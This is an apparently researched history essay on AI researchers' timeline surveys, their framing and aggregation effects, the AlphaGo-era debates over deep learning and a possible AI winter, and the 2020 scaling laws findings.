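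In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the 2,652 researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 524 replies, of which 289 contained usable forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that level by 2060.

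| Survey | Year | Replies | What machines must be able to do | 50% year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI authors, 101 roboticists (rates not given) | Most professions as well as a typical person | 2061, 2065 |
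| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 of 406 (40%) | 90% of paid tasks; 99% of them | 2043; 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | More than 90% of relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |

Three of these surveys agree on a date close to 2060, but their questions described different levels of ability. Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and took the matching results as a sign that the finding was robust. However, his question was about a machine that matches a typical person in most professions, which should come well before one that beats every worker at everything. If both groups of respondents had weighed the definitions carefully, Walsh's date should have been earlier. The 2019 survey also used a lower bar than the 2016 survey, yet produced practically the same year. Either researchers had become more pessimistic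 in between or, more likely, many of them answered a vaguer question than the one they were given, something like "When will AI be as good as people?"

### How three answers become one date

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2061 date from three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate a probability for any year, then combined the curves.

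They used a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero, rises and levels off towards 100%. One number sets its shape and another sets how far it stretches along the time axis. A computer chooses the two numbers that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Because every gamma curve approaches 100%, the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

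Suppose only three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, had replied. Gamma curves of the same simple shape fit all their answers closely. Each curve gives the probability after *t* years as 1 − (1 + *t*/θ)e^(−*t*/θ), where θ, the stretch, is about 18 years for Ana, 27 for Ben and 107 for Carla.

| | 10% likely within | 50% likely within | 90% likely within | Curve at 45 years | Curve at 54 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
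| Ana | 10 years | 30 years | 70 years | 72% | 80% |
| Ben | 15 years | 45 years | 105 years | 50% | 60% |
| Carla | 60 years | 180 years | 420 years | 7% | 9% |
| Mean | | | | 43% | 50% |
| Median | | | | 50% | 60% |

To combine the curves by the median, an analyst takes the middle of the three probabilities at each date. The middle probability reaches 50% after 45 years, which is Ben's answer. The mean is only 43% by then, because Carla's curve has barely risen, and it takes until about year 54 to reach 50%. Choosing the mean over the median therefore moves the combined forecast nine years later, though the three answers are the same. An unusually early respondent would have moved the mean in the other direction. Averaging the three 50% years would give 85 years, because Carla's 180 counts in full. The same effect appears on a larger scale in Müller and Bostrom's raw answers, where the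 median 50% year was 2040 but the mean was 2081.

Grace and colleagues used the mean of the probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested this and other choices on the data from ESPAI's 2023 round. The type of curve hardly mattered. Curves that passed through all three of a respondent's points led to almost the same combined forecast as gamma curves, which often missed one of them. In one case, a gamma curve gave 99.98% for a date to which the respondent had given 90%.

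Using the median instead of the mean made a bigger difference. It lowered the estimated probability that HLMI would arrive by the early years and raised the probability that it would arrive by the later ones. A few respondents who are nearly certain that HLMI will come early can raise the mean for early years, and a few who doubt it will ever come can lower the mean for later years. The median does not depend on how extreme those answers are. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was better.

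The mean and median methods can agree near the 50% mark, where early and late forecasts roughly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly the same 50% year for their 2019 data. When they reworked the 2016 answers with the median method, they got 2058, close to the published 2061, so that date does not depend much on the choice of method. The 10% chance within nine years is less reliable, because a fairly small number of confident optimists could have produced it.

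### Two ways of asking, and the dates they produced

The wording of the questions affected the results far more than the arithmetic did. The 2016 survey contained two framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by what it asks.

Grace and colleagues asked most respondents about HLMI but asked some about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for FAOL. The forecasts for a 10% chance also differed, at nine years for HLMI and 20 for FAOL. The answers to the two questions should have been about the same, since a job is made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

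Respondents from Europe, Asia and North America all expected the automation of AI research to take 80 years or more, even though the HLMI group expected machines to master "every task", which must include AI research, in 45 years.

The FAOL questions differed in context as well as definition. Adamczewski points out that in the 2023 round, where the gap was still 69 years, the FAOL questions came after questions about particular occupations. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and shop assistants may have more obstacles in mind than someone who starts from an abstract definition. If so, this may also have affected Walsh's dates, since his respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before answering his question about HLMI.

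*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, offers a simpler explanation: full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents to the 2023 question were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both. He instead pooled the answers to the two questions. For the 2023 data, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance in 2073, while the usual method gives 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for FAOL.

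The other framing effect in 2016 came from whether people were asked for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in which year HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They gave the rest three future dates and asked how likely HLMI was by each. Both sets of answers describe points on the same kind of curve, so they should agree on average, but people who named years gave earlier forecasts. The regression coefficient was −0.34 on a logarithmic scale, or about 29% less time to HLMI. If one person's probabilities implied 50 years, a similar person naming years would have said about 36.

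The evidence for the size of this effect in 2016 is fairly weak (p = 0.04), but the effect appeared in every forecasting question of that survey and in the pilot studies. Zhang and colleagues found it again in 2019, and it was larger. They describe the forecasts as 57% shorter, but their coefficient of −0.57 means about 43%.

Nobody has established why this happens or which form gives better forecasts, and Grace and colleagues averaged the two. One possible reason is that "In what year will it be 50% likely?" assumes that it will happen, while "How likely is it in 20 years?" lets a doubter answer zero. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only for years, so their dates are probably earlier than a mix of both forms would have given. This would explain at least part of the difference between the last two surveys, one of which gave 2043 and the other 2060 for similar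 thresholds of about 90% of tasks.

### Whether "more than 25 years" means unworried

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled 193 of its Fellows, researchers elected for long and significant contributions, on his behalf. Walsh names Hinton, Norvig and Brooks among those who took part. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 Fellows who replied (41%), none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never.

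Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September. The headline was that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years off was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so the 92.5% who had chosen one of the last two answers could not be worried about it.

Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had worked on the 2016 ESPAI, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was very worried. Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence coming soon, and he thought the dates in his own survey were too early. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change,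 and that he could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll can prove. It measured scepticism about timing, but Etzioni used it as evidence about precaution. As with Ng's remark about Mars, it also matters how long the safety work would take, and the Fellows were not asked about that. Only a quarter of them answered "never", and those people were presumably unworried.

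Dafoe and Russell's evidence for widespread concern was also weak. They cited Müller and Bostrom's group of most-cited authors, more than half of whom saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad or extremely bad effect on humanity. That group had only 29 members, who on average gave a 60% chance of a good or extremely good outcome. In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data and left the rest of the disagreement for time to settle.

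Better evidence already existed from the 2016 ESPAI, in which machine-learning researchers responded to Russell's own argument, excerpted from his *Edge* essay. Seventy per cent said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, though only 5% placed it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems, and about 8% thought it more valuable. Nearly half wanted society to give higher priority to AI safety research in general. Neither magazine headline described these researchers well, since most took the danger seriously but, like Ng, did not think it was time to work on it.

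### Did quiet researchers privately expect AGI?

The surveys rule out one explanation for researchers' public silence, that nearly all of them thought human-level machines were impossible or centuries away. Among the most-cited researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed, the median estimate for when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing was 2050. Hinton's 2015 forecast of 2070 or later would have been on the late side in any of these surveys. Many researchers who never raised the subject at work would name a date that they or their children might live to see if asked in confidence.

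Four out of five authors contacted for the large surveys of 2016 and 2019 did not reply, and their views are harder to determine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known critic, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey and let them quote his reason: "Even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased and is a waste of time." If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the published dates are earlier than researchers as a whole expected. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. The two from highly cited authors gave earlier dates than most of their group, which is mildly reassuring, but these answers are far too few to settle the question.

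Grace and colleagues compared the people who replied in 2016 with a sample of those who did not. The respondents had fewer citations, an average of about 2,700 versus 4,500, and had spent less time in the field. Among respondents, neither citations nor time in the field was associated with earlier or later forecasts, so this imbalance alone should not have changed the result much. But people with a particular opinion may still have been less likely to reply, which a comparison of careers would not show.

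Two-fifths of the people who replied to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 214 in all, did not answer its forecasting questions. The survey also covered ethics, governance and immigration. A technical error had removed some questions for part of the sample, so it is not known how many of the 214 declined to forecast and how many were never asked.

A more serious difficulty is that many respondents may not have had a timeline until someone asked for one. In 2016 only 39% said that they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Forecasts also moved by 77 years when the question changed from tasks to occupations, which should not happen if beliefs are settled. The forecasts of HLMI also did not seem to follow from views about nearer problems. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers brought forward their dates for 13 of 18 specific milestones, including a machine-written bestseller,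 which moved from 2059 to 2034. Their date for HLMI did not change, and in 2019 respondents who expected the milestones early were no more likely than others to expect HLMI early.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the original respondents the 2016 question again. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could easily be chance, but this is the only direct record from these years of the same researchers giving their timelines twice, and it shows no sign that three more years of deep learning had led them to expect it sooner.

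"Moderate" therefore describes the combined forecast better than it describes the individual researchers. The forecasts that Grace and colleagues averaged varied enormously, from people who were nearly sure of HLMI within a couple of decades to people who gave it little chance this century, and averaging them produced a mid-century date. The surveys are good evidence that researchers who kept quiet in public did not share a private conviction that AGI was impossible, but much weaker evidence that they privately expected it by any particular date.

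## 2016–2020: researchers argue against hype, and some forecast a new winter

In March 2016, two months before AI Impacts sent out its first survey, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. It won the first three games, and so the match, before Lee won one. The result gave researchers a reason to discuss AGI in public. Someone concluded in a post on Slashdot that "we don't need any big new breakthroughs to get to true AI", and several well-known researchers disagreed. Researchers had mostly been reticent until then, but over the next four years these sceptics and others explained openly and in detail why they thought AGI was not close. Some also warned of a new AI winter.

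### What AlphaGo showed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are more possible positions than atoms in the universe, so no program can examine them all. Deep Blue's programmers faced a smaller version of this problem in chess, and they wrote a formula that combined more than 8,000 factors to judge how good a position was. Nobody managed to write such a formula for Go. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen explains in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that top players rely on intuition and will say, for example, that a position has "good shape".

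DeepMind had AlphaGo learn this judgement instead, as Silver and Hassabis (2016) describe in *AlphaGo*. Its researchers trained a neural network on 30 million moves by human experts until it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time, up from a previous record of 44%. They then improved it by having it play thousands of games against itself, and used those games to train a second network to estimate who would win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations, using the first network to pick out promising moves and the second to evaluate positions without following every line to the end of the game.

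Silver and Hassabis called these methods "general purpose" and hoped one day to extend them to climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. Byford interviewed Hassabis the morning after the first game for *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Hassabis contrasted AlphaGo with Deep Blue, whose programmers had coded grandmasters' knowledge by hand. He said the only route to intelligence was to "do learning from the ground up and be general".

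Miles Brundage, who studied the pace of progress in AI, thought this contrast was too simple. The day before the match began, his *AlphaGo and AI Progress* pointed out that DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, some of them experts in computer Go, and that part of the search used features of the game that people had designed. The program's strength also depended heavily on hardware, ranging from amateur to professional level with the number of processors it ran on. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics cards. On the smallest set-up DeepMind tested, the program was perhaps no better than the best existing ones.

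Brundage concluded that DeepMind had demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems", which does not imply much progress towards general systems. The same distinction had applied to DeepMind's Atari program. A general system would have to use what it learned on one task to do another. Brundage wrote that research on this ability, called transfer, had not yet produced a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo.

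But he also concluded that if extra processors alone could take a program from amateur to professional level, there was no reason for progress to stop at human ability, and other existing methods might improve in the same way. This favoured the optimists, and in retrospect it was the more important observation, because scaling produced most of the surprises of the following decade.

Brundage was less impressed by the claim that AlphaGo had beaten expert forecasts. DeepMind had announced that experts expected computers to need at least ten more years, and press accounts emphasized how sudden the victory was. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a rival program, had said something like this. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in computer Go and forecast superhuman play within four years, which was off by only a year. Michael Bowling, who had developed a leading poker program, told Brundage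 in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Nobody had surveyed the field, so AlphaGo is weak evidence that AI researchers in general underestimate progress.

LeCun gave the best-known answer to the Slashdot post. Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quotes him calling the post's claim "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He compared intelligence to a cake. The cake itself was unsupervised learning, which needs neither labels nor a score and which, he said, accounts for most of what people and animals learn. The icing was supervised learning, in which people label the right answers, and the cherry on top was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. He said researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, and there might be further obstacles that nobody knew about.

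LeCun had some reason to play down the result, because his own laboratory had a Go program that had not yet beaten a professional. In a Facebook post on 12 March, reprinted by Netimperative, he congratulated DeepMind and asked whether it could do the same without training on human games. Hassabis had already told Byford that DeepMind would try this within months. DeepMind succeeded in 2017 with a successor that learned only by playing itself. This met LeCun's challenge but did not answer his main objection, because the new program still learned by trial and error in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

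In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, John Langford of Microsoft noted that DeepMind's Atari results were unimpressive on about a quarter of the games. He suspected that the program's occasional random moves explored too locally to find strategies whose rewards came only much later. Researchers had methods that explored far more efficiently, but these relied on a table of situations instead of a neural network, which made them impractical for complex problems. Langford wrote that people who worked on these techniques generally understood this, but that it seemed to be "getting lost in translation to public news reports", and he feared that disappointment would follow.

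Nielsen was more enthusiastic than either of them. He thought AlphaGo was part of an extremely important development, because computer scientists had tried for decades to build systems that could capture intuition. But he warned against concluding that computers, which could already do logic, now had everything they needed. People use the word "intuition" for many different mental activities, and a network that handles one of them well may be no good at another. Hassabis was also cautious in his own account of the match, reposted on a blog as *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo* (2017). He wrote that AI was "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks. DeepMind and its critics thus disagreed less about how far off AGI was than about whether general learning methods were the way to reach it.

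### Why the critics thought AGI was not close

Rodney Brooks, the former head of MIT's AI laboratory, was mainly concerned with how slowly technology spreads. *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) tried to explain the errors behind what he called "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and what it would do to jobs. Brooks criticized a MarketWatch story which said that robots would take half of today's jobs in 10 to 20 years, calling its claims "ludicrous" (extract reprinted in Morris, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*). He said that no robots were doing one of the kinds of work in question, and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of them doing it (quoted in Boing Boing, *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future*, 2017).

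Brooks thought that many AI researchers and pundits imagined the world to be digital already, so that a new AI system would immediately change what happened on the factory floor. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes his reply that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to deploy widely than people expect. This is a stronger objection to forecasts about jobs than to forecasts of AGI itself, because a machine could match people at every task in a laboratory and still replace very few of them for decades.

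Like Ng, he also used his scepticism to argue against precaution. He wrote that mistaken predictions made people fear things that were not going to happen, including an AI with values different from ours that might try to destroy us. But slow deployment is only partly reassuring, because the danger Bostrom and Russell described could come from a single very capable system.

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), which gave dates for what he expected to happen in driverless cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to review the predictions every year until 2050, which made them much easier to check than those of most people on either side.

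Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had compared Hinton's work to a better ladder, listed ten problems with neural networks in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), among them that they need too much data, cannot tell causes from correlations, and are hard to inspect or trust. He traced many of these problems to the networks' poor performance on cases unlike their training data.

Marcus had shown this in 1997 with a simple task, in which a small network received a number and had to return the same number. He wrote the numbers in binary (14 is 1110 and 15 is 1111), with one input and one output for each digit. He trained the network only on even numbers. It learned to return these correctly, including some it had not seen, but when he gave it 15 it returned 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so during training the correct final digit had always been 0. A person would notice the rule "repeat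 the input" and apply it to any number, but the network had learned a pattern that held only for even numbers.

Networks had improved greatly since 1997, but Marcus found the same weakness in recent research. A widely shared video of DeepMind's program playing the Atari game *Breakout* included the comment that the program "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor and found that it failed if they moved the paddle to a different height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the network had no concept of a wall and had learned only what to do in very particular circumstances. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions about a passage of text. When they inserted a misleading sentence into the passage, such as one about an invented football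 game, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

These examples are good evidence about the networks of the time, but weaker evidence for Marcus's conclusion that AGI needs something besides deep learning. One remedy for networks that fail outside their training data is to give them so much varied data that very little falls outside it. Marcus knew of this remedy but thought it worked better for images than for language. He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches, and he gave no date for AGI.

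François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, objected to the way his colleagues measured progress. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills, and identifies intelligence with the latter. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and learning it takes general ability. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can give it skill without general ability, either by building in their own knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying practically unlimited training data.

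Chollet illustrates this with a program that stores an enormous table of situations in a video game, with a suitable action for each. When a situation isn't in the table, the program uses the action for the most similar one. If the table is large enough, the program will play very well, but its developers will have learned nothing about how to build a machine that can cope with something new. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to such a table.

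His main real-world example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

People had long accused critics of AI of deciding that a task did not require intelligence as soon as a machine could do it. Chollet replied that no single task could have shown intelligence in a machine. He argued that a proper test would use many tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen before, and would take into account how much the system knew at the start and how much practice it needed. His attempt at such a test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before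 and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Developers could not write a program for each ARC puzzle, since they would not know the test puzzles in advance. But ARC may have a flaw similar to the one Chollet found in chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of competing definitions of AGI, raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet accepted that methods derived from deep learning might turn out to generalise much better, but said that beating people at games could not show it.

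### Who gained from hype and from restraint

Chollet also complained that companies staged heavily publicised contests against champions and presented them as steps towards general intelligence. OpenAI, for example, called Five "a step towards advanced AI systems" that could handle the complexity of the real world. The rewards could be large. After AlphaGo's first win, a Google representative told Hassabis that more than 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that certain companies with an interest in doing so had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities during the 2010s.

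Journalists had their own reasons to prefer a dramatic story, and they could exaggerate either AI's progress or researchers' doubts about it. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described the match as a decisive step towards artificial intelligence "overtaking the natural variety". Information Age reported that LeCun had dismissed the victory as "not true artificial intelligence", but in the remarks it quoted, he rejected only Slashdot's claim that no more breakthroughs were needed.

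Researchers had more to lose from hype than the companies that gained from it. When a company makes an exciting promise, it gets the attention and the money. If the promise fails and funders lose faith in AI, every researcher in the field may suffer, including those who promised nothing. Researchers who depended on grants and their scientific reputation therefore had a good reason to lower expectations, whatever they privately believed about AGI. Langford gave this reason explicitly and asked his colleagues to encourage a "balanced view of successes". In 2018, Popular Science reported fears of a winter and concluded that the only way to prevent one was "calculated silence" and a lot of hard work, much the same advice Drew McDermott had given in 1984.

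The critics had differing interests. LeCun ran a competing laboratory, although his employer, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly congratulated DeepMind on a "historic milestone". Marcus had founded an AI startup, later bought by Uber, whose researchers had also found weaknesses in game-playing networks. Chollet worked for Google, whose parent company owned DeepMind, and so had little obvious reason to belittle AlphaGo. Most of their arguments did not require readers to trust them, because anyone could count the characters OpenAI Five could play or see what happened when someone moved the paddle.

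### The forecast of a new winter, step by step

Those who forecast a new winter predicted a chain of events like the one that later histories credit to Schank and McDermott. Progress in deep learning would stall, and driverless cars, its most heavily promoted application, would not arrive on time. The press and the public would then turn against AI, and investors would withdraw.

Several researchers thought that progress was already stalling. Popular Science cited Filip Piekniewski's view that deep learning had slowed in recent years. Marcus opened his appraisal with a remark Chollet had made in December 2017, that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory". In January 2020 the BBC asked researchers whether a winter was coming. Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, said there was "a general feeling of plateau". Edward Grefenstette, who had moved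 from DeepMind to Facebook, said that scaling up data and computation had brought impressive advances but was not a suitable answer to every problem.

Most of the people the BBC spoke to did not expect a collapse. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics in Sheffield, preferred the term "AI autumn", and several others agreed. Katja Hofmann of Microsoft spoke of a transition to a new phase. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought AI was still in its "wonder years", and Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind expected the next decade to bring renewed efforts at general-purpose AI.

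The plateau was the first part of the forecast to fail. Within months OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (LLM) that got much of its ability from its scale. Chollet may still have been right about vision and speech, where deep learning had already made its largest gains, but diminishing returns on those problems were weak evidence of what the same methods could do on others. The researchers who spoke of a plateau were also giving an impression, and the BBC's article contains no measurement of progress that could have supported or contradicted it.

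The sceptics had stronger evidence about driverless cars. Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the roads in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. In March 2018 an Uber car in driverless mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Later that year Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said on a podcast that he doubted the dates because test cars still needed a human safety driver to intervene occasionally. For the cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s, he said, the industry would have to reduce these interventions by more than 60% every year, but it had managed 20% in some years and less than 10% in others.

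If interventions fall by 60% a year, they reach a hundredth of their starting level in about five years. At 20% a year this takes about 21 years, and at 5% about 90.

All three companies missed their dates. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise later ran the first regular driverless taxi service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. But *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and that Cruise had not been entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed Cruise in December 2024. The technology had not failed, though, and by then Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had become the clear leader.

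Marcus had argued in 2018 that if driverless cars disappointed people as chatbots had, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. Driverless cars did disappoint people, but no such downturn followed, partly because LLMs gave investors something else to be excited about. *AI Winter Sets In* had already suggested other reasons: AI was earning significant revenue, and research depended less than ever on governments and institutions, which had made the cuts of the 1970s. DeepLearning.AI had an interest in denying that a winter was near, because it sells courses in deep learning, but its argument has held up better than Marcus's. It also fits the history of expert systems, which collapsed when most customers found them too hard to maintain. In 2018 and 2019, by contrast, companies were making money from uses of deep learning that didn't depend on the success of driverless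 cars.

The forecast's claims about the press and the public also turned out to be doubtful. *AI Winter Sets In* described how poor earnings at large AI companies might turn coverage from optimism to "relentless criticism". A rough test came in 2019, when Alphabet reported that DeepMind had cost it $570 million as of 2018. Some observers warned that the whole industry might lose confidence, but it did not. Public enthusiasm was also less necessary than the forecast assumed. One researcher told the BBC anonymously that the public already believed AI to be "a sinister technology", yet funding continued.

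Brooks still expected a winter in January 2024. After the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, he said a winter "may" be just around the corner and advised readers to "get your thick coats now", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). His forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said only that a winter "may" be near.

### Criticisms that outlived the forecast

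Brooks's more specific forecasts have done better than his warnings of winter. In his 2026 review he judged that his 2018 predictions had "held up pretty well" and had, if anything, been slightly too optimistic. He had forecast that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that researchers had already published the key paper behind it. LLMs fit both predictions. People generally accepted them as the next big thing in 2023, and the paper that introduced their underlying design had appeared in 2017. But Brooks admits he had no idea it would be LLMs.

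He also grades his own predictions, with a separate category for advances that seem to have arrived much sooner than he expected but that, in his view, fall short of what the companies promised because people are secretly helping the machines. This category could become an excuse for wrong predictions, but he has evidence of such help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked many intersections. The company explained that its cars could treat an unlit traffic light as a stop sign, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Ten years after Musk's promise, the leading driverless service still depended partly on remote staff.

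In early 2025 Brooks made the same argument about LLMs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or of replacing scientists with AI programs. He said that extravagant predictions were as old as the field, and that the only difference this time was that they had "leaked out into the world at large".

Some of Marcus's criticisms have held up better than others. He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on problems of common sense, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to solve such problems with deep learning. LLMs now answer these questions easily, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so his complaint that networks need too much data still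 stands. His concerns about trust and transparency also remain. Brooks predicts that in the decade to 2036, useful LLMs will have to explain which data led to which outputs, and will need much machinery around them to keep them under control, most of which nobody has invented.

Recent models score close to the maximum on Chollet's first test, but his distinction remains relevant. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves one of these puzzles has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases or has only produced the right grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on ARC, compares running costs and finds that some systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Chollet used "efficiency" mainly to mean how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to learn something new, which is not quite the same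 as running cost. But a gap that large does support his original complaint that a score alone shows little about how a machine achieved it.

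## 2020–2022: large language models divide the field

In January 2020, the BBC reported "a general feeling of plateau", but that same month Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models improved smoothly and predictably as they grew. This gave new support to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger versions of existing neural networks, trained on more data, would be enough or nearly enough to reach AGI.

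For researchers who accepted the scaling hypothesis, AGI became a technical question. Earlier forecasts had depended on when someone would have a new idea, and there was no good way to predict that. If scale was what mattered, researchers could train small models, measure how fast they improved, and estimate how much a larger one would cost and how well it would perform. Other people could check the estimate, so a researcher could defend it without seeming unrealistic.

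Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had already argued for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), writing that the most effective methods over 70 years had been general ones that "leverage computation". In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to build in what they knew about the problem. This was satisfying and helped in the short term, but progress levelled off, and methods that used far more computation for search or learning overtook it. In a DARPA speech competition in the 1970s, for example, statistical programs beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton's explanation was that researchers plan as if they will never have more computation, because it keeps getting cheaper but over slightly longer periods than a typical research project.

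Sutton's examples are all problems that yielded to computation, so they can't show that every problem will. The lesson also favours general methods over hand-built ones without singling out language models. He wanted machines that "can discover like we can", rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered. A model trained on human writing arguably fits the second description better.

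### What a tenfold increase does

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters, the adjustable weights of a network, to 1.5 billion. The training text contained up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

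For models with enough data and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. The exponent α, about 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows. The constant N_c, about 8.8 × 10^13, makes the curve fit the data. Its value depends on how the researchers split text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

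A model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower, since the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

| Parameters | Loss according to the formula | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10% |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 14% |
| 150 billion | 1.62 | 20% |

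The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities. Only the top row lies within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

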